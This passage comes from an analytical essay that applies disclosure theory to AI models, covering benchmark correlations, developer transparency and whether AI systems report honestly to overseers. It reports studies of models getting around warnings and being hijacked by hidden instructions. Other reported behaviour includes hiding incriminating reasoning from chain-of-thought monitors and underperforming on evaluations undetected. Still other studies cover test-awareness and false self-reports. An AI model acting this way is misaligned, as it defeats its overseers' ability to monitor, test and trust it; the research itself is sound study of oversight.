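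Further findings support the link between uncertainty and non-answers. After CDP introduced an annual fee for signatories, firms that faced more uncertainty reduced their non-answers by more than firms that faced less, possibly because firms learn more about what an investor wants when the investor has to pay to sign. The link also remained after the study controlled for the main private channels through which managers and investors talk. Analysts asked more climate questions on earnings calls with firms that had given many non-answers the year before, which suggests that the missing information mattered to them.

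One weakness of the ownership measure is that investors who do not sign may be indifferent to the climate, rather than have unknown views about it. A firm with indifferent owners has little reason to spend time on a long questionnaire, so it would give more non-answers even if it knew exactly what its owners thought. Disagreement in public opinion has less of this problem, because a divided public is not the same as an uninterested one, but countries with divided publics may differ in other ways, such as their reporting rules.

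Silence at both extremes could also have other explanations. Very clean firms might stay silent because they already have a good reputation (countersignaling), and very dirty ones because they have something to hide. But silence at the extremes increases with uncertainty about investors, which favours Bond and Zeng's explanation because countersignaling would not obviously predict it. This pattern still does not show that the firms are risk-averse, which their theory requires.

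### Unranked types and unknown weights

None of these studies isolates the case in which types are unranked and the sender does not know the receiver's weights. Farina and Leccese vary the number of attributes but keep a type that is worst on all of them. Hagenbach and Perez-Richet remove the worst-case type in some games, but through payoffs that both players know. The climate study comes closest to unknown weights, but its data do not capture firms' attitude to risk or everything they know about their own performance. Buyers do rank the magazines in Sun's study differently, but only 13 of those magazines won awards.

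An experiment with the four applicants could distinguish between the explanations. Senders would draw the scores of A, B, C or Z, and each receiver would care about one of the two scores. The experimenter would vary whether the receiver announces which score counts, and whether the sender's payoff rises proportionally or less than proportionally with the payment. In theory, A and B can both stay silent alongside Z only if the score is unannounced and the payoff rises less than proportionally. If they stayed silent about equally often in all four versions, naive receivers or limited reasoning would be a better explanation than insurance. If they disclosed even in the version that allows pooling, this would show that senders and receivers can settle on full disclosure although silence would be safer for A and B.

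## Can AI systems be ranked from worst to best?

Developers and outside testers score AI systems on dozens of attributes, such as skill at coding, refusal of dangerous requests and honesty about mistakes. The more closely these attributes rise and fall together, the more likely it is that one system dominates another, rather than the two being unranked like applicants A and B. The lack of a ranking does not stop unraveling by itself, but the insurance between A and B was possible only because neither dominated the other.

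### The probability of dominance

Suppose that two systems have K attributes, that the attributes are independent of one another, and that there are no ties. The first system is better on any one attribute with probability 1/2, so it is better on all K with probability (1/2)^K. The second system has the same chance of being better on all K. The probability that one of them dominates the other is therefore

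2 × (1/2)^K = 2^(1 − K)

This is 50 per cent for 2 attributes, about 6 per cent for 5 and 0.2 per cent for 10.

A skeptical receiver needs only a worst type to assume, not a ranking of every pair. But a type that is worst on every attribute is even rarer than a pair that can be ranked. Among n systems, the chance that the same one comes last on all K attributes is n^(1 − K), or 1 in 10,000 for ten systems and five attributes.

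The attributes of real systems are correlated, because more computing power and better training data improve many skills at once. The next table gives the probability of dominance if scores follow a normal distribution and every pair of attributes has the same correlation r.

| Attributes | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 77% |
| 5 | 6% | 33% | 53% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 18% | 40% |

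### One factor behind capability scores

Most evidence about correlation comes from benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Researchers use factor analysis to find how few hidden numbers per system can predict its scores on many benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applies this method to 156 language models and 10 widely used benchmarks. A single factor accounts for 75 per cent of the variance in scores, and every benchmark has a loading above 0.76 on it, meaning that its scores follow the factor closely.

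Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines 39 benchmarks into one number called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies a related method to the data behind this index to find the weighted sums of scores that capture the most variation. The best sum captures about half of the variation and gives the benchmarks similar, positive weights, so a model that does well on one benchmark tends to do well on the others.

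In a separate analysis, Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank the models they have in common. The median rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same field, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different fields, though the method notes give these two figures the other way round. If scores are normally distributed, two benchmarks with a rank correlation of 0.73 agree on which of two models is better about 77 per cent of the time.

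This figure probably overstates how much benchmarks agree about the systems a receiver would choose between. Epoch AI notes that correlations between benchmarks tend to be higher when the models tested span a wide range of release dates, since models released far apart rank in the same order on almost any test. Buyers and regulators usually compare recent systems, which differ less in general capability, so each system's particular strengths and weaknesses affect the ranking more.

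Some of those strengths follow a pattern. Epoch AI found a second dimension, smaller than general capability and only borderline significant. Models that score high on it are good at agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps with software tools, but weaker at vision and mathematics. The five highest were all Anthropic's Claude models, and the five lowest were all from its competitor OpenAI. Epoch AI suggests that the difference reflects Anthropic's priorities. If developers have to work on each skill separately, models from different developers may remain unranked even if they all keep improving.

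Researchers do not agree on how many factors there are. The *ADELE technical blog* cites two 2023 studies, one that found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) and another that found only one. It attributes such disagreements partly to the choice of tests, because factor analysis can reveal the structure of a set of abilities only if the tests cover most of them.

Newer models differ in their particular strengths as well as in the general factor. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both came out in September 2026. Business Today's *Anthropic introduces Claude Opus 5.5, its new lower cost AI model* reports that Opus 5.5 scored 66.4 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0 against 57.9 per cent for Astra, but that Astra did better on a related benchmark, Terminal-Bench-Science. Neither model dominates the other even on these two measures of capability. An index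 can still rank them, but the ranking depends on the index. Mowshowitz, in *AI #195*, writes that the later GPT-6.2 Astra matches Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch AI's index and is three points behind it on the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models.

### Why a good fit is not dominance

One factor can account for 75 per cent of the variance in ten benchmarks and still leave most pairs of systems unranked. If all ten benchmarks are equally related to the factor, any two of them have a correlation of 0.75, as in the last column of the table above, and one system dominates the other in only 40 per cent of pairs. The remaining pairs are unranked because each system beats the other on at least one benchmark.

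The probability also depends on the gap in general capability between the two systems. The next table uses the same ten benchmarks and gives this gap in standard deviations of the factor across all systems.

| Gap in general capability | Chance that the stronger system wins on one given benchmark | Chance that one system dominates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 4% |
| 1 | 89% | 31% |
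| 2 | 99% | 93% |

Two systems with equal general capability are no more likely to be ranked than if the ten attributes were independent. But a model from several years ago is almost certainly worse than a current one on every capability benchmark.

A single factor can also predict every score exactly without ranking any two systems. Suppose general capability alone determines how useful a system is for research and for cyberattacks, and increases both. If the receiver wants research help and fears cyberattacks, the more capable of any two systems is better on the first attribute and worse on the second, so neither ranks above the other. High correlations between attributes help with ranking only if systems that are better for the receiver on one attribute tend to be better on the others.

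Measurement error has the opposite effect, since it can make systems look unranked when they are not. Suppose one system is better on all ten attributes, but each benchmark has an independent 10 per cent chance of putting the two in the wrong order. The published scores would then put that system ahead on all ten only 35 per cent of the time.

### Whether safety rises with capability

*Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) found that model rankings on many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with general capability. If this held for every safety attribute, the more capable system would usually be safer, and dominance would be common. Later studies have found a less uniform pattern.

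Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept the 48 benchmarks on which the models differed enough and the results were reliable. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is meant to measure, such as reasoning or bias, and calculated how closely the model rankings agreed within and between groups. Capability benchmarks mostly agreed with one another. Knowledge benchmarks agreed with reasoning benchmarks about as well as they did with one another, so the two concepts were hard to tell apart.

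Safety benchmarks meant to measure the same thing often disagreed. Within each of three categories (refusal of harmful requests, detection of unsafe content, and bias), the correlations between benchmarks were frequently close to zero or negative. Whether one model appears less biased than another may therefore depend on which bias benchmark the tester used. Desai and colleagues do not conclude that the benchmarks are badly made, because a concept such as bias may itself consist of several attributes. Either way, a single safety score can hide the fact that systems are unranked, as an overall score of 0.5 hid the difference between A and B.

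The clearest conflict was that models better at refusing harmful requests tended to be worse at accepting harmless ones. Desai and colleagues also tested whether one hidden trait or two separate traits better predicted a model's individual answers on two benchmarks. Using separate traits improved the prediction about five times as much for pairs that combined refusal with over-refusal as for pairs of capability benchmarks. If a receiver cares about both refusing harmful requests and accepting harmless ones, this conflict alone will leave many pairs of models unranked.

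Scores on other safety benchmarks did improve with capability, but this may be weak evidence about safety. In one question from BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark, Maria and John often go to the gym together and the model must say who is strong. The right answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons poorly. Rankings by accuracy on BBQ agreed more closely with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with those on other bias benchmarks. A more capable model can therefore get a better bias score without being less biased.

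Scores on benchmarks for privacy and unsafe behaviour had a strong negative correlation with scores on capability benchmarks. This makes one system less likely to dominate another if higher scores on the privacy and behaviour benchmarks mean better behaviour, and more likely if those scores count failures.

Benchmarks also agreed partly because of how testers scored them. Benchmarks on which another language model grades free-text answers tended to agree with one another, whatever they were meant to measure. When Desai and colleagues distinguished three scoring methods, using the same method predicted agreement about twice as strongly as measuring the same concept.

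Agents, AI systems that take actions rather than only answering questions, raise the same problem. Wang, Han and Shang (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on four agent-safety benchmarks. The three benchmarks with broad coverage ranked the same 18 models differently. Two of the four benchmarks were R-Judge, which tests whether a model can recognize risks in records of what agents did, and AgentHarm, which tests whether a model complies with harmful requests. Their rank correlation was −0.64 across seven models, which suggested a trade-off, but +0.02 across 18, which gives about the same chance of a ranking as two independent attributes. Trade-offs or dominance seen in a handful of systems may therefore not hold in a larger group.

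Wang and colleagues also tested whether safer agents were better at ordinary tasks. After adjusting for how much the models knew, they detected no further link between any of the three safety scores and success on a benchmark of customer-service tasks. The strongest link, a correlation of 0.72, was between AgentHarm and a separate test of harmful compliance, which makes sense because both measure the same kind of behaviour.

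More capable agents may do worse on some attributes. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports what it describes as preliminary evidence from several benchmarks that more capable models are more vulnerable to attack or more prone to misbehave on their own. A buyer who wants an agent that is both capable and safe would then face the same choice as an employer choosing between A and B.

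### Audits of many behaviours

Dominated pairs are hard to count across separate benchmarks because the benchmarks come from different makers and cover different models. Developers have therefore started to score many behaviours in one audit. In an automated behavioural audit, one AI system plays the user and the surroundings in simulated scenarios, and another grades the tested model's behaviour. Anthropic has publicly released one such tool, Petri, and used it for external comparisons when it assessed Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

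These audits come close to ranking successive models from one developer. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a set of notes on the Mythos Preview results, reports improvements, often large, on essentially all safety and alignment measures, without more refusals of harmless requests. On a scale from 1 (best) to 10, Mythos Preview scored about 1.4 for misaligned behaviour and about 1.05 for cooperating with misuse. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that this later model has the best audit scores of any model so far. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*, adds that it did better than other recent Claude models on nearly every measure in about 2,000 scenarios.

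A model that improves on nearly every attribute may still get worse on one, and an audit may miss it. In the Mythos Preview audit, evaluation awareness (signs that the model recognizes a test) was about 30 per cent higher than in an earlier model. According to the notes, the rise came more from how the model phrased its refusals than from a change in its reasoning. But if a model behaves better because it recognizes a test, its good scores on other behaviours are weaker evidence of how it will behave in use.

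Comparisons between developers are less common. In 2025, Anthropic used an automated audit to help assess models from two developers. None was egregiously misaligned, but all behaved in concerning ways in some simulated tests. Anthropic was somewhat concerned about misuse and sycophancy, a tendency to flatter or agree with the user, in every model except OpenAI's o3. Being ahead on two behaviours is not enough to establish that o3 dominated the others.

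### Counting the ranked pairs

A table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) allows an exact count. OpenAI placed four of its models in realistic workplace software, such as email and sales programs, and recorded how often each model caused each of seven kinds of harm. The tasks were deliberately difficult, but each had a safe solution. OpenAI ran the tasks with and without a confirmation policy, an instruction that tells the model when to ask the user for approval. Each cell below gives the percentage without the policy, then the percentage with it.

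| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized transactions | 33.5 / 5.3 | 24.6 / 4.6 | 38.0 / 7.4 | 6.8 / 4.3 |
| Data exfiltration | 15.4 / 8.5 | 9.6 / 4.6 | 14.1 / 8.8 | 4.3 / 4.5 |
| Destructive action | 2.4 / 0.0 | 2.4 / 0.0 | 2.9 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Service disruption | 0.6 / 0.6 | 0.6 / 0.3 | 0.8 / 1.0 | 0.0 / 0.3 |
| Security weakening | 7.3 / 2.1 | 4.7 / 0.3 | 8.1 / 1.9 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
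| Unauthorized external communication | 15.6 / 7.3 | 10.6 / 6.6 | 12.9 / 8.4 | 1.7 / 1.4 |
| Circumventing restrictions | 0.4 / 0.0 | 0.4 / 0.4 | 0.4 / 0.2 | 0.0 / 0.0 |

Four models make six pairs. A lower rate is better on every outcome.

| Pair | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Astra and Luna | Astra dominates | Astra dominates |
| Astra and Terra | Astra dominates | Astra dominates |
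| Astra and Sol | Astra dominates | Astra dominates |
| Terra and Luna | Terra dominates | Unranked |
| Terra and Sol | Terra dominates | Unranked |
| Luna and Sol | Unranked | Unranked |
| Ranked pairs | 5 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

If the seven outcomes were independent, each pair of systems would have a 1 in 64 chance of being ranked. The high number of ranked pairs suggests that one tendency, perhaps a general readiness to go beyond what the user has authorized, lies behind most of the outcomes. The outcomes are also closely related by design.

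Some of the reversals are too small to mean much. With the policy, Terra loses its dominance over Luna and Sol only because it circumvented restrictions in 0.4 per cent of cases, compared with 0.0 per cent for Luna and 0.2 per cent for Sol. If differences of less than half a percentage point count as ties, all four systems can be ranked with the policy, with Astra best, followed by Terra, Luna and Sol. Without the policy, Luna and Sol still cannot be ranked, because Luna's rate of unauthorized communications was 2.7 percentage points higher than Sol's but its rate of unauthorized transactions was 4.5 points lower.

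OpenAI also tested these models on HealthBench Professional, a benchmark of how well they help clinicians. Sol has the highest rate on four of the seven outcomes with or without the policy, but it scored 60.5, ahead of Terra at 57.7 and Luna at 55.7. If this score is added as an eighth attribute, Terra no longer dominates Sol, and the number of ranked pairs without the policy falls from five to four. Astra scored 64.7 and still dominates the other three.

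### Attributes that got worse

Astra also did better than Sol on three measures outside this table. When a warning blocked a task, Sol looked for a way around it in 64 per cent of runs and Astra in 19 per cent. In tests by an outside company, Gray Swan, hidden instructions took control of Sol within 15 attempts 27.0 per cent of the time, compared with 8.5 per cent for Astra. In a simulation of coding work inside OpenAI, Astra received about 53 per cent fewer flags than Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour.

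However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. Overseers often read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts, to check whether it is about to do something harmful. Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include incriminating details. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on an evaluation without being detected. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade its monitors.

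This reversal leaves Astra and Sol unranked for anyone who cares about monitoring. It also affects the evidence on other attributes, because OpenAI identified misaligned behaviour in the coding simulation by examining the chain of thought. A model that reveals less in its chain of thought could receive fewer flags without behaving better. The tests that counted actions, such as unauthorized transactions, are less affected.

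Claude Opus 5.5 has a different mix of gains and losses. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that it handled conversations about biological weapons better than Claude Opus 5 did, but those about surveillance and influence operations worse. It matched or beat Opus 5 on every reported test of hidden instructions. In tests of security work without Anthropic's usual extra safeguards, it helped with legitimate and dual-use tasks more often than any other model compared, but it also refused malicious requests least often. Desai and colleagues found the same conflict between refusal and over-refusal across 53 models.

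Some new models bring no clear reversal. Anthropic described the earlier Claude Opus 5 as comparable to or better than Claude Opus 4.8 across its agentic safety tests, and by that description Opus 5 nearly dominates on those attributes. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, reports gains over Mythos 5 in coding and scientific reasoning and mixed results on standard safety tests.

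The general factor is therefore a good guide for a buyer who wants a capable system and can choose among models from several years, but a poor one for an overseer who compares recent models on refusal, monitorability and resistance to misuse. A single reversal on any of these leaves two models unranked. These reversals are not just noise, since the change in Astra's monitorability was clear enough for OpenAI to list it among the most important safety facts about the release.

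Receivers may even disagree about whether more of an attribute is better. Astra is OpenAI's first model to reach the level of cyber capability the company calls Critical, meaning that, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. A security team testing its own defences would see this as a strength, and a regulator worried about attacks would see it as a danger. Like the feature in Sun's model of magazines, cyber capability has no worst value that all receivers would agree on.

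## Do AI developers and AI systems meet the model's conditions?

Many AI systems cannot be ranked, but applicants A and B stayed silent together for other reasons too. They knew their own scores and could either prove them or say nothing. They did not know which skill the employer wanted, and either their payoff was concave or the employer made a pass-or-fail decision.

AI developers and AI systems might both be in the same position as the model's senders. A developer reports on its models to regulators, customers and the public. An AI system reports on itself to an overseer, usually the developer's staff, who decide whether to release it, restrict it or retrain it.

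### What developers know about their models

A developer usually knows more than it publishes. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) reports that Google released the model without a model card, the document in which developers describe a model and its tests. On 2 April 2025 a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". A week later Google still had not published the card. Google had test results, so ignorance does not explain the missing card, though a slow publication process might.

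Developers know less about what happens after release. IBM and Writer, which sell models to businesses, disclose that they lack information about how their customers use them. Developers who modify someone else's model may know even less. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a safety card for models whose parameters anyone can download and retrain. The card includes a warning that safety results apply only to the release the developer tested, not to retrained copies, and a space for listing what the developer has not tested. Without such a list, readers cannot tell a developer that is hiding a result from one that has none, and this uncertainty can keep senders silent even when they differ on only one attribute.

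### Whether outsiders can check the claims

Grossman assumed that buyers can check a seller's claims for free after the sale, but buyers of AI models mostly can't.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 96.5 per cent of combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the reports left out at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Where a developer and an outside party had both reported results, the outside party gave the settings 16.6 per cent of the time and the developer never did. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2 per cent of pairs of model and benchmark. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than a 5 per cent threshold in about half of cases.

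A score reported without its settings is a vague message, because several levels of skill could have produced it. A skeptical reader would assume that the developer chose the settings that make the model look best, just as Grossman's buyers assume that "at least six apples" means exactly six.

Detailed reports have similar gaps. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares this card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Outsiders cannot reproduce several of the card's strongest benchmark results, because they depend on Anthropic's internal test methods, large computing budgets or configurations that the public cannot use. Anthropic had also stopped disclosing some details about contamination (the presence of test questions in a model's training data), but it still disclosed more about this than OpenAI and Google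 did.

Outside audits do not fully solve the problem. *Audit Cards* (2025) reports that most evaluation reports leave out the auditors' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and access to the model. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares reports on tests of whether models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It finds all of them weak on examples of test questions and on the conditions under which testers tried to draw out the model's full ability.

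Some of these omissions have a good reason. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) notes that full transcripts would help outside evaluators verify a developer's results but might also reveal hazardous information. It suggests that developers redact the dangerous parts or restrict who can read the riskiest reports. A developer can then prove its claims to a few receivers but not to the public.

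### Which items developers leave out

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 items, giving one point for each item a developer adequately disclosed. The average score was about 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The average was 58 in 2024, but Wan and colleagues replaced more than half of the items and made others stricter, so the drop may not mean that developers have become that much less open.

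| Item | Developers that disclose it, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Terms of use | 13 |
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| Types of safeguard built into the model | 8 |
| Results of risk tests, at release | 4 |
| How well the safeguards work | 3 |
| Code and prompts to repeat the capability tests | 2 |
| Computing power used in the final training run | 2 |
| Code and prompts to repeat the risk tests | 1 |
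| Overlap between training data and test questions | 0 |

The insurance argument does not explain most of this silence. A hid her scores because some employers would value them and others would not, whereas receivers broadly agree on what would be good news about safeguards or overlap with test questions. Wan and colleagues suggest a simpler reason why developers disclose more about capability tests than risk tests. Capability results help sell a model, while risk results could help harmed customers sue the developer.

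Developers withhold other items because disclosing them is costly. They face copyright lawsuits over their training data, and Anthropic settled one for $1.5 billion. They may also regard their use of computing power as a trade secret. Bertomeu and colleagues show that full disclosure remains an equilibrium despite such costs, unless some sender would do worse by disclosing and paying the cost than by being taken for the worst type. A lawsuit of this size could make disclosure the worse choice for a developer, even if customers assumed the worst about its silence.

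Other surveys find the same kind of omission. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards and found that over 90 per cent included technical categories of information, but often fewer than half included safety-critical ones. University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports on an index of AI agents in which researchers found no public information for 198 of 1,350 entries. The gaps were concentrated in safety and in how agents interact with other systems. Only four agents had their own system cards.

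Unraveling also requires receivers to be skeptical of silence, and even researchers who study these omissions hesitate to be. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026) examines the public documents for 14 widely used image and video generators. Several popular generators had no card, and among the systems with cards, only OpenAI's two Sora models had sections on child safety and child sexual abuse material. The paper cautions against taking missing documents to mean missing safeguards. This is fair to a developer that has safeguards but has not described them. But if receivers follow this advice, they will not penalize a developer that stays silent because it has no safeguards.

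### How the index scores a missing item

The Transparency Index gives 0 for a missing item, like the employer who announces that a missing score will count as 0. But it gives a point for any disclosed item, however bad the news is. Under this scoring, Applicant A would get one point out of two for proving only her technical score, and two for also proving that she has no skill with clients. Hiding bad news can therefore never raise a developer's score.

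The index also gives the point to a developer that lacks some information, if the developer says so and names the party that has it. This lets honest but uninformed senders separate themselves from those with something to hide.

Developers still leave most items blank, probably because a low score does them little harm. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of developers that agreed to submit a report fell from 74 per cent in 2024 to 30 per cent in 2025. Reasons for declining included being too busy and thinking that this kind of transparency did not suit a company with business customers.

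Some nondisclosure also seems to be unplanned. After Wan and colleagues sent each developer its draft score, developers clarified or added to their disclosures on an average of 19 items, and the average score rose by about 10 points. A developer that had carefully chosen what to hide would not have changed its disclosures so much after a few emails and meetings.

### What reporting laws leave to choice

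California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) came into force on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review. It requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a report before deploying a new model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that the report must give basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also publish the results of their catastrophic risk assessments and say whether outside evaluators took part, though the law does not require them to use outside evaluators.

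Large developers assess these risks under safety frameworks they write themselves. A developer with a weak framework can comply fully and find little, like Jiang's aircraft manufacturers when they skip test flights. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), leading developers' frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear rules about who makes decisions.

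Developers can also change their frameworks. DLA Piper (2025) notes that the law requires developers to publish and justify any "material modification" within 30 days but does not define the term. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (July 2026) reported the institute's view that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened earlier commitments.

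SB 53 also allows redactions on four grounds, according to JD Supra's *California SB 53*: trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The developer must describe the nature of each redaction and keep the full text for five years. A redaction is easier to notice than an omission, so it gives readers a better reason to be skeptical, but the permitted grounds also give every developer a respectable explanation for redacting.

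European Union law relies more on reports to regulators. Wan and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires little public disclosure from model developers, and that its Code of Practice only encourages signatories to consider publishing what they document. The Act does require a public summary of the data used to train a model. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, found in March 2026 that OpenAI, Google and xAI had not published one. Of the five summaries they could assess, mostly from small open-source teams, four met the Act's standard, so the work of preparing a summary is unlikely to be what stops the largest companies. Developers faced no penalties under the Act at the time, as these were due to start only in August 2026.

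### What developers expect from receivers

A developer can predict some of the weights that receivers use. The Transparency Index publishes its items and counts each one equally, and SB 53 states what a report must contain. Enterprise customers also have fairly clear needs, because they take on some of a model's risks when they build it into their products. Developers that sell mainly to businesses scored more than twice as high on the index as those that sell to both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that enterprise customers have more use for the information. The difference in scores fits the prediction that senders disclose more when they know what receivers want, but it also fits the simpler explanation that enterprise customers read the documents and consumers do not.

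The weights of other receivers are less clear. In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) ask what information developers should publish, for whom and for which decisions. They would have less reason to ask if receivers had already announced what they wanted. Wallace works for the Partnership on AI, which has published its own recommendations on disclosure. Developers also address several audiences at once, which can give them a reason to stay silent even when they know what each audience wants.

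None of these studies measures developers' attitude to risk. A developer with many customers whose tastes are independent should act almost as if it were risk-neutral, like the seller with many buyers. But one bad response from courts, lawmakers or the public affects the whole business. Insurance against such a response is a plausible motive, but still a conjecture.

There is slightly more evidence for a pass-or-fail payoff. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, ranked in the middle of the index, from fourth to eighth. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a high one. Their payoff would then be nearly flat above some standard, like that of a seller whose product is good enough to sell without further proof. But the similar scores are weak evidence of a threshold,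 since similar size or legal advice could also produce them.

The law usually does not make the receiver's decision pass-or-fail. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report, but does not require a regulator to approve the report before the model is released. The clearest pass-or-fail decision is the developer's own choice of whether to release a model, and the developer sets the standard for that choice.

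### What an AI system knows about itself

An overseer who asks a system how it would behave can learn something only if the system can predict its own behaviour. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Looking Inward*. They trained one language model to predict properties of its own answers to hypothetical questions, then trained a second model to predict the first one's answers from examples. The first model still predicted its own answers better than the second did, which suggests that it had some information about its own tendencies that the examples did not contain. The effect appeared on simple tasks, but Binder and colleagues could not produce it on more complex ones.

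The models in that experiment are old, and newer ones may do better. But an overseer mostly wants to know about complex behaviour, such as whether an agent would get around a security warning to finish a job. A system that behaves differently when it recognizes a test may also have no single tendency to report. None of these studies has shown that a system knows its own safety attributes as well as applicant A knows her scores.

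### Whether an AI system reports truthfully

The overseer can check some reports against records. If an agent claims to have finished a task, logs may show whether it did. A claim about what the system would do in a situation that has not arisen is much harder to check.

Joglekar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-5 to report its own failures. After each answer, the model had to write a separate account, called a confession, of whether it had followed its instructions. The researchers rewarded the confession only for honesty, and it did not affect the reward for the answer. When the model had lied or left out a shortcoming in its answer, it often admitted this in the confession, and training modestly improved the honesty of its confessions.

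This method resembles a mandatory list because the model has to address compliance every time. It also removes the penalty for admitting a failure, at least during training. Outside training, an overseer who reads a confession may restrict or retrain the model, and the experiment does not show what would happen if a model took this into account.

*Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) tests how one model's reports depend on what it knows about the receiver's standard. The model played games in which it had to find a target site and lock it in with a matching token. It could also halt and declare a result, which the experiment compared with the true state of the game. In some games, the opening instructions included one extra sentence explaining that only locking in the target completed the quest.

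| Outcome | Standard hidden | Standard explained |
|---|---|---|
| Games that the model halted | 43 of 59 | 10 of 58 |
| Games with a false declaration | 18 of 59 | 0 of 58 |
| Games in which it tried to lock in the target | 4 of 59 | 42 of 58 |

False declarations fell partly because the model halted less often, and it makes a declaration only when it halts. It probably also became less likely to make a false declaration when it did halt. It made none in ten halts, and at the earlier rate the chance of that would have been less than 1 per cent. But ten halts are too few to show that the model had become reliable. If it still made a false declaration in a quarter of halts, it would make none in ten about 6 per cent of the time.

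These false declarations violate the assumption that senders cannot lie. But the experiment does support the idea that a sender reports differently when it knows how the receiver will judge it.

### Whether an AI system can choose silence

GPT-6 Astra left incriminating details out of its answers and chain of thought, mostly in tests where it was instructed to evade monitoring. This shows that it can omit facts when told to, but not that it would weigh the overseer's likely response and choose silence for its own benefit.

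*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) models an AI that does make such choices. The AI protects a defender, who may be strong or weak, against an attacker, and it can prove which type the defender is. If the defender is strong, the AI proves it, because the attacker then stays away. The attacker therefore infers from silence that the defender is weak. In the example, an AI that kept quiet about a strong defender would provoke a major attack and cut the defender's payoff from 3 to 0.

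This is ordinary unraveling, and it leaves the defender worse off on average than having no AI. The AI could avoid the loss by committing in advance to reveal nothing, but without that commitment it cannot credibly stay silent. The AI in this game reports on someone else and can prove everything it reports, so the result does not directly apply to a system that describes its own tendencies.

### Whether an AI system knows the overseer's priorities

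Developers often publish a specification, a document that describes how a model should behave and which goals come first. In principle, a developer that publishes one announces the overseer's weights. The Transparency Index has a group of items on model behaviour, including permitted behaviour and the standing instructions a model receives in a product. On average, developers disclosed 67 per cent of these items, one of the highest rates in the index.

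Published priorities can still be unclear. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave 12 leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI scenarios written to force a choice between two legitimate principles. The models responded substantially differently in more than 70,000 cases, and such disagreement was a strong sign that the specification was contradictory or ambiguous.

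In the running example, the employer knows which skill it wants, and only the applicant is uncertain. But if a specification leaves the balance between honesty and helpfulness open, the overseer may not have decided on any weights. Training may then settle the weights in practice, because the people or programs that grade a model's answers have to prefer one answer to another. A model trained on many such grades may learn the average weights fairly accurately, even if the specification is ambiguous. If the sender is risk-neutral, knowing the average weights is enough to restore unraveling.

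### The shape of an AI system's payoff

Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to increase its average reward. A sure reward of 0.5 and an even chance of 1 or 0 have the same average, so this training favors neither. A model that had learned only to maximize reward would be risk-neutral in reward, and A and B would have no reason to insure each other.

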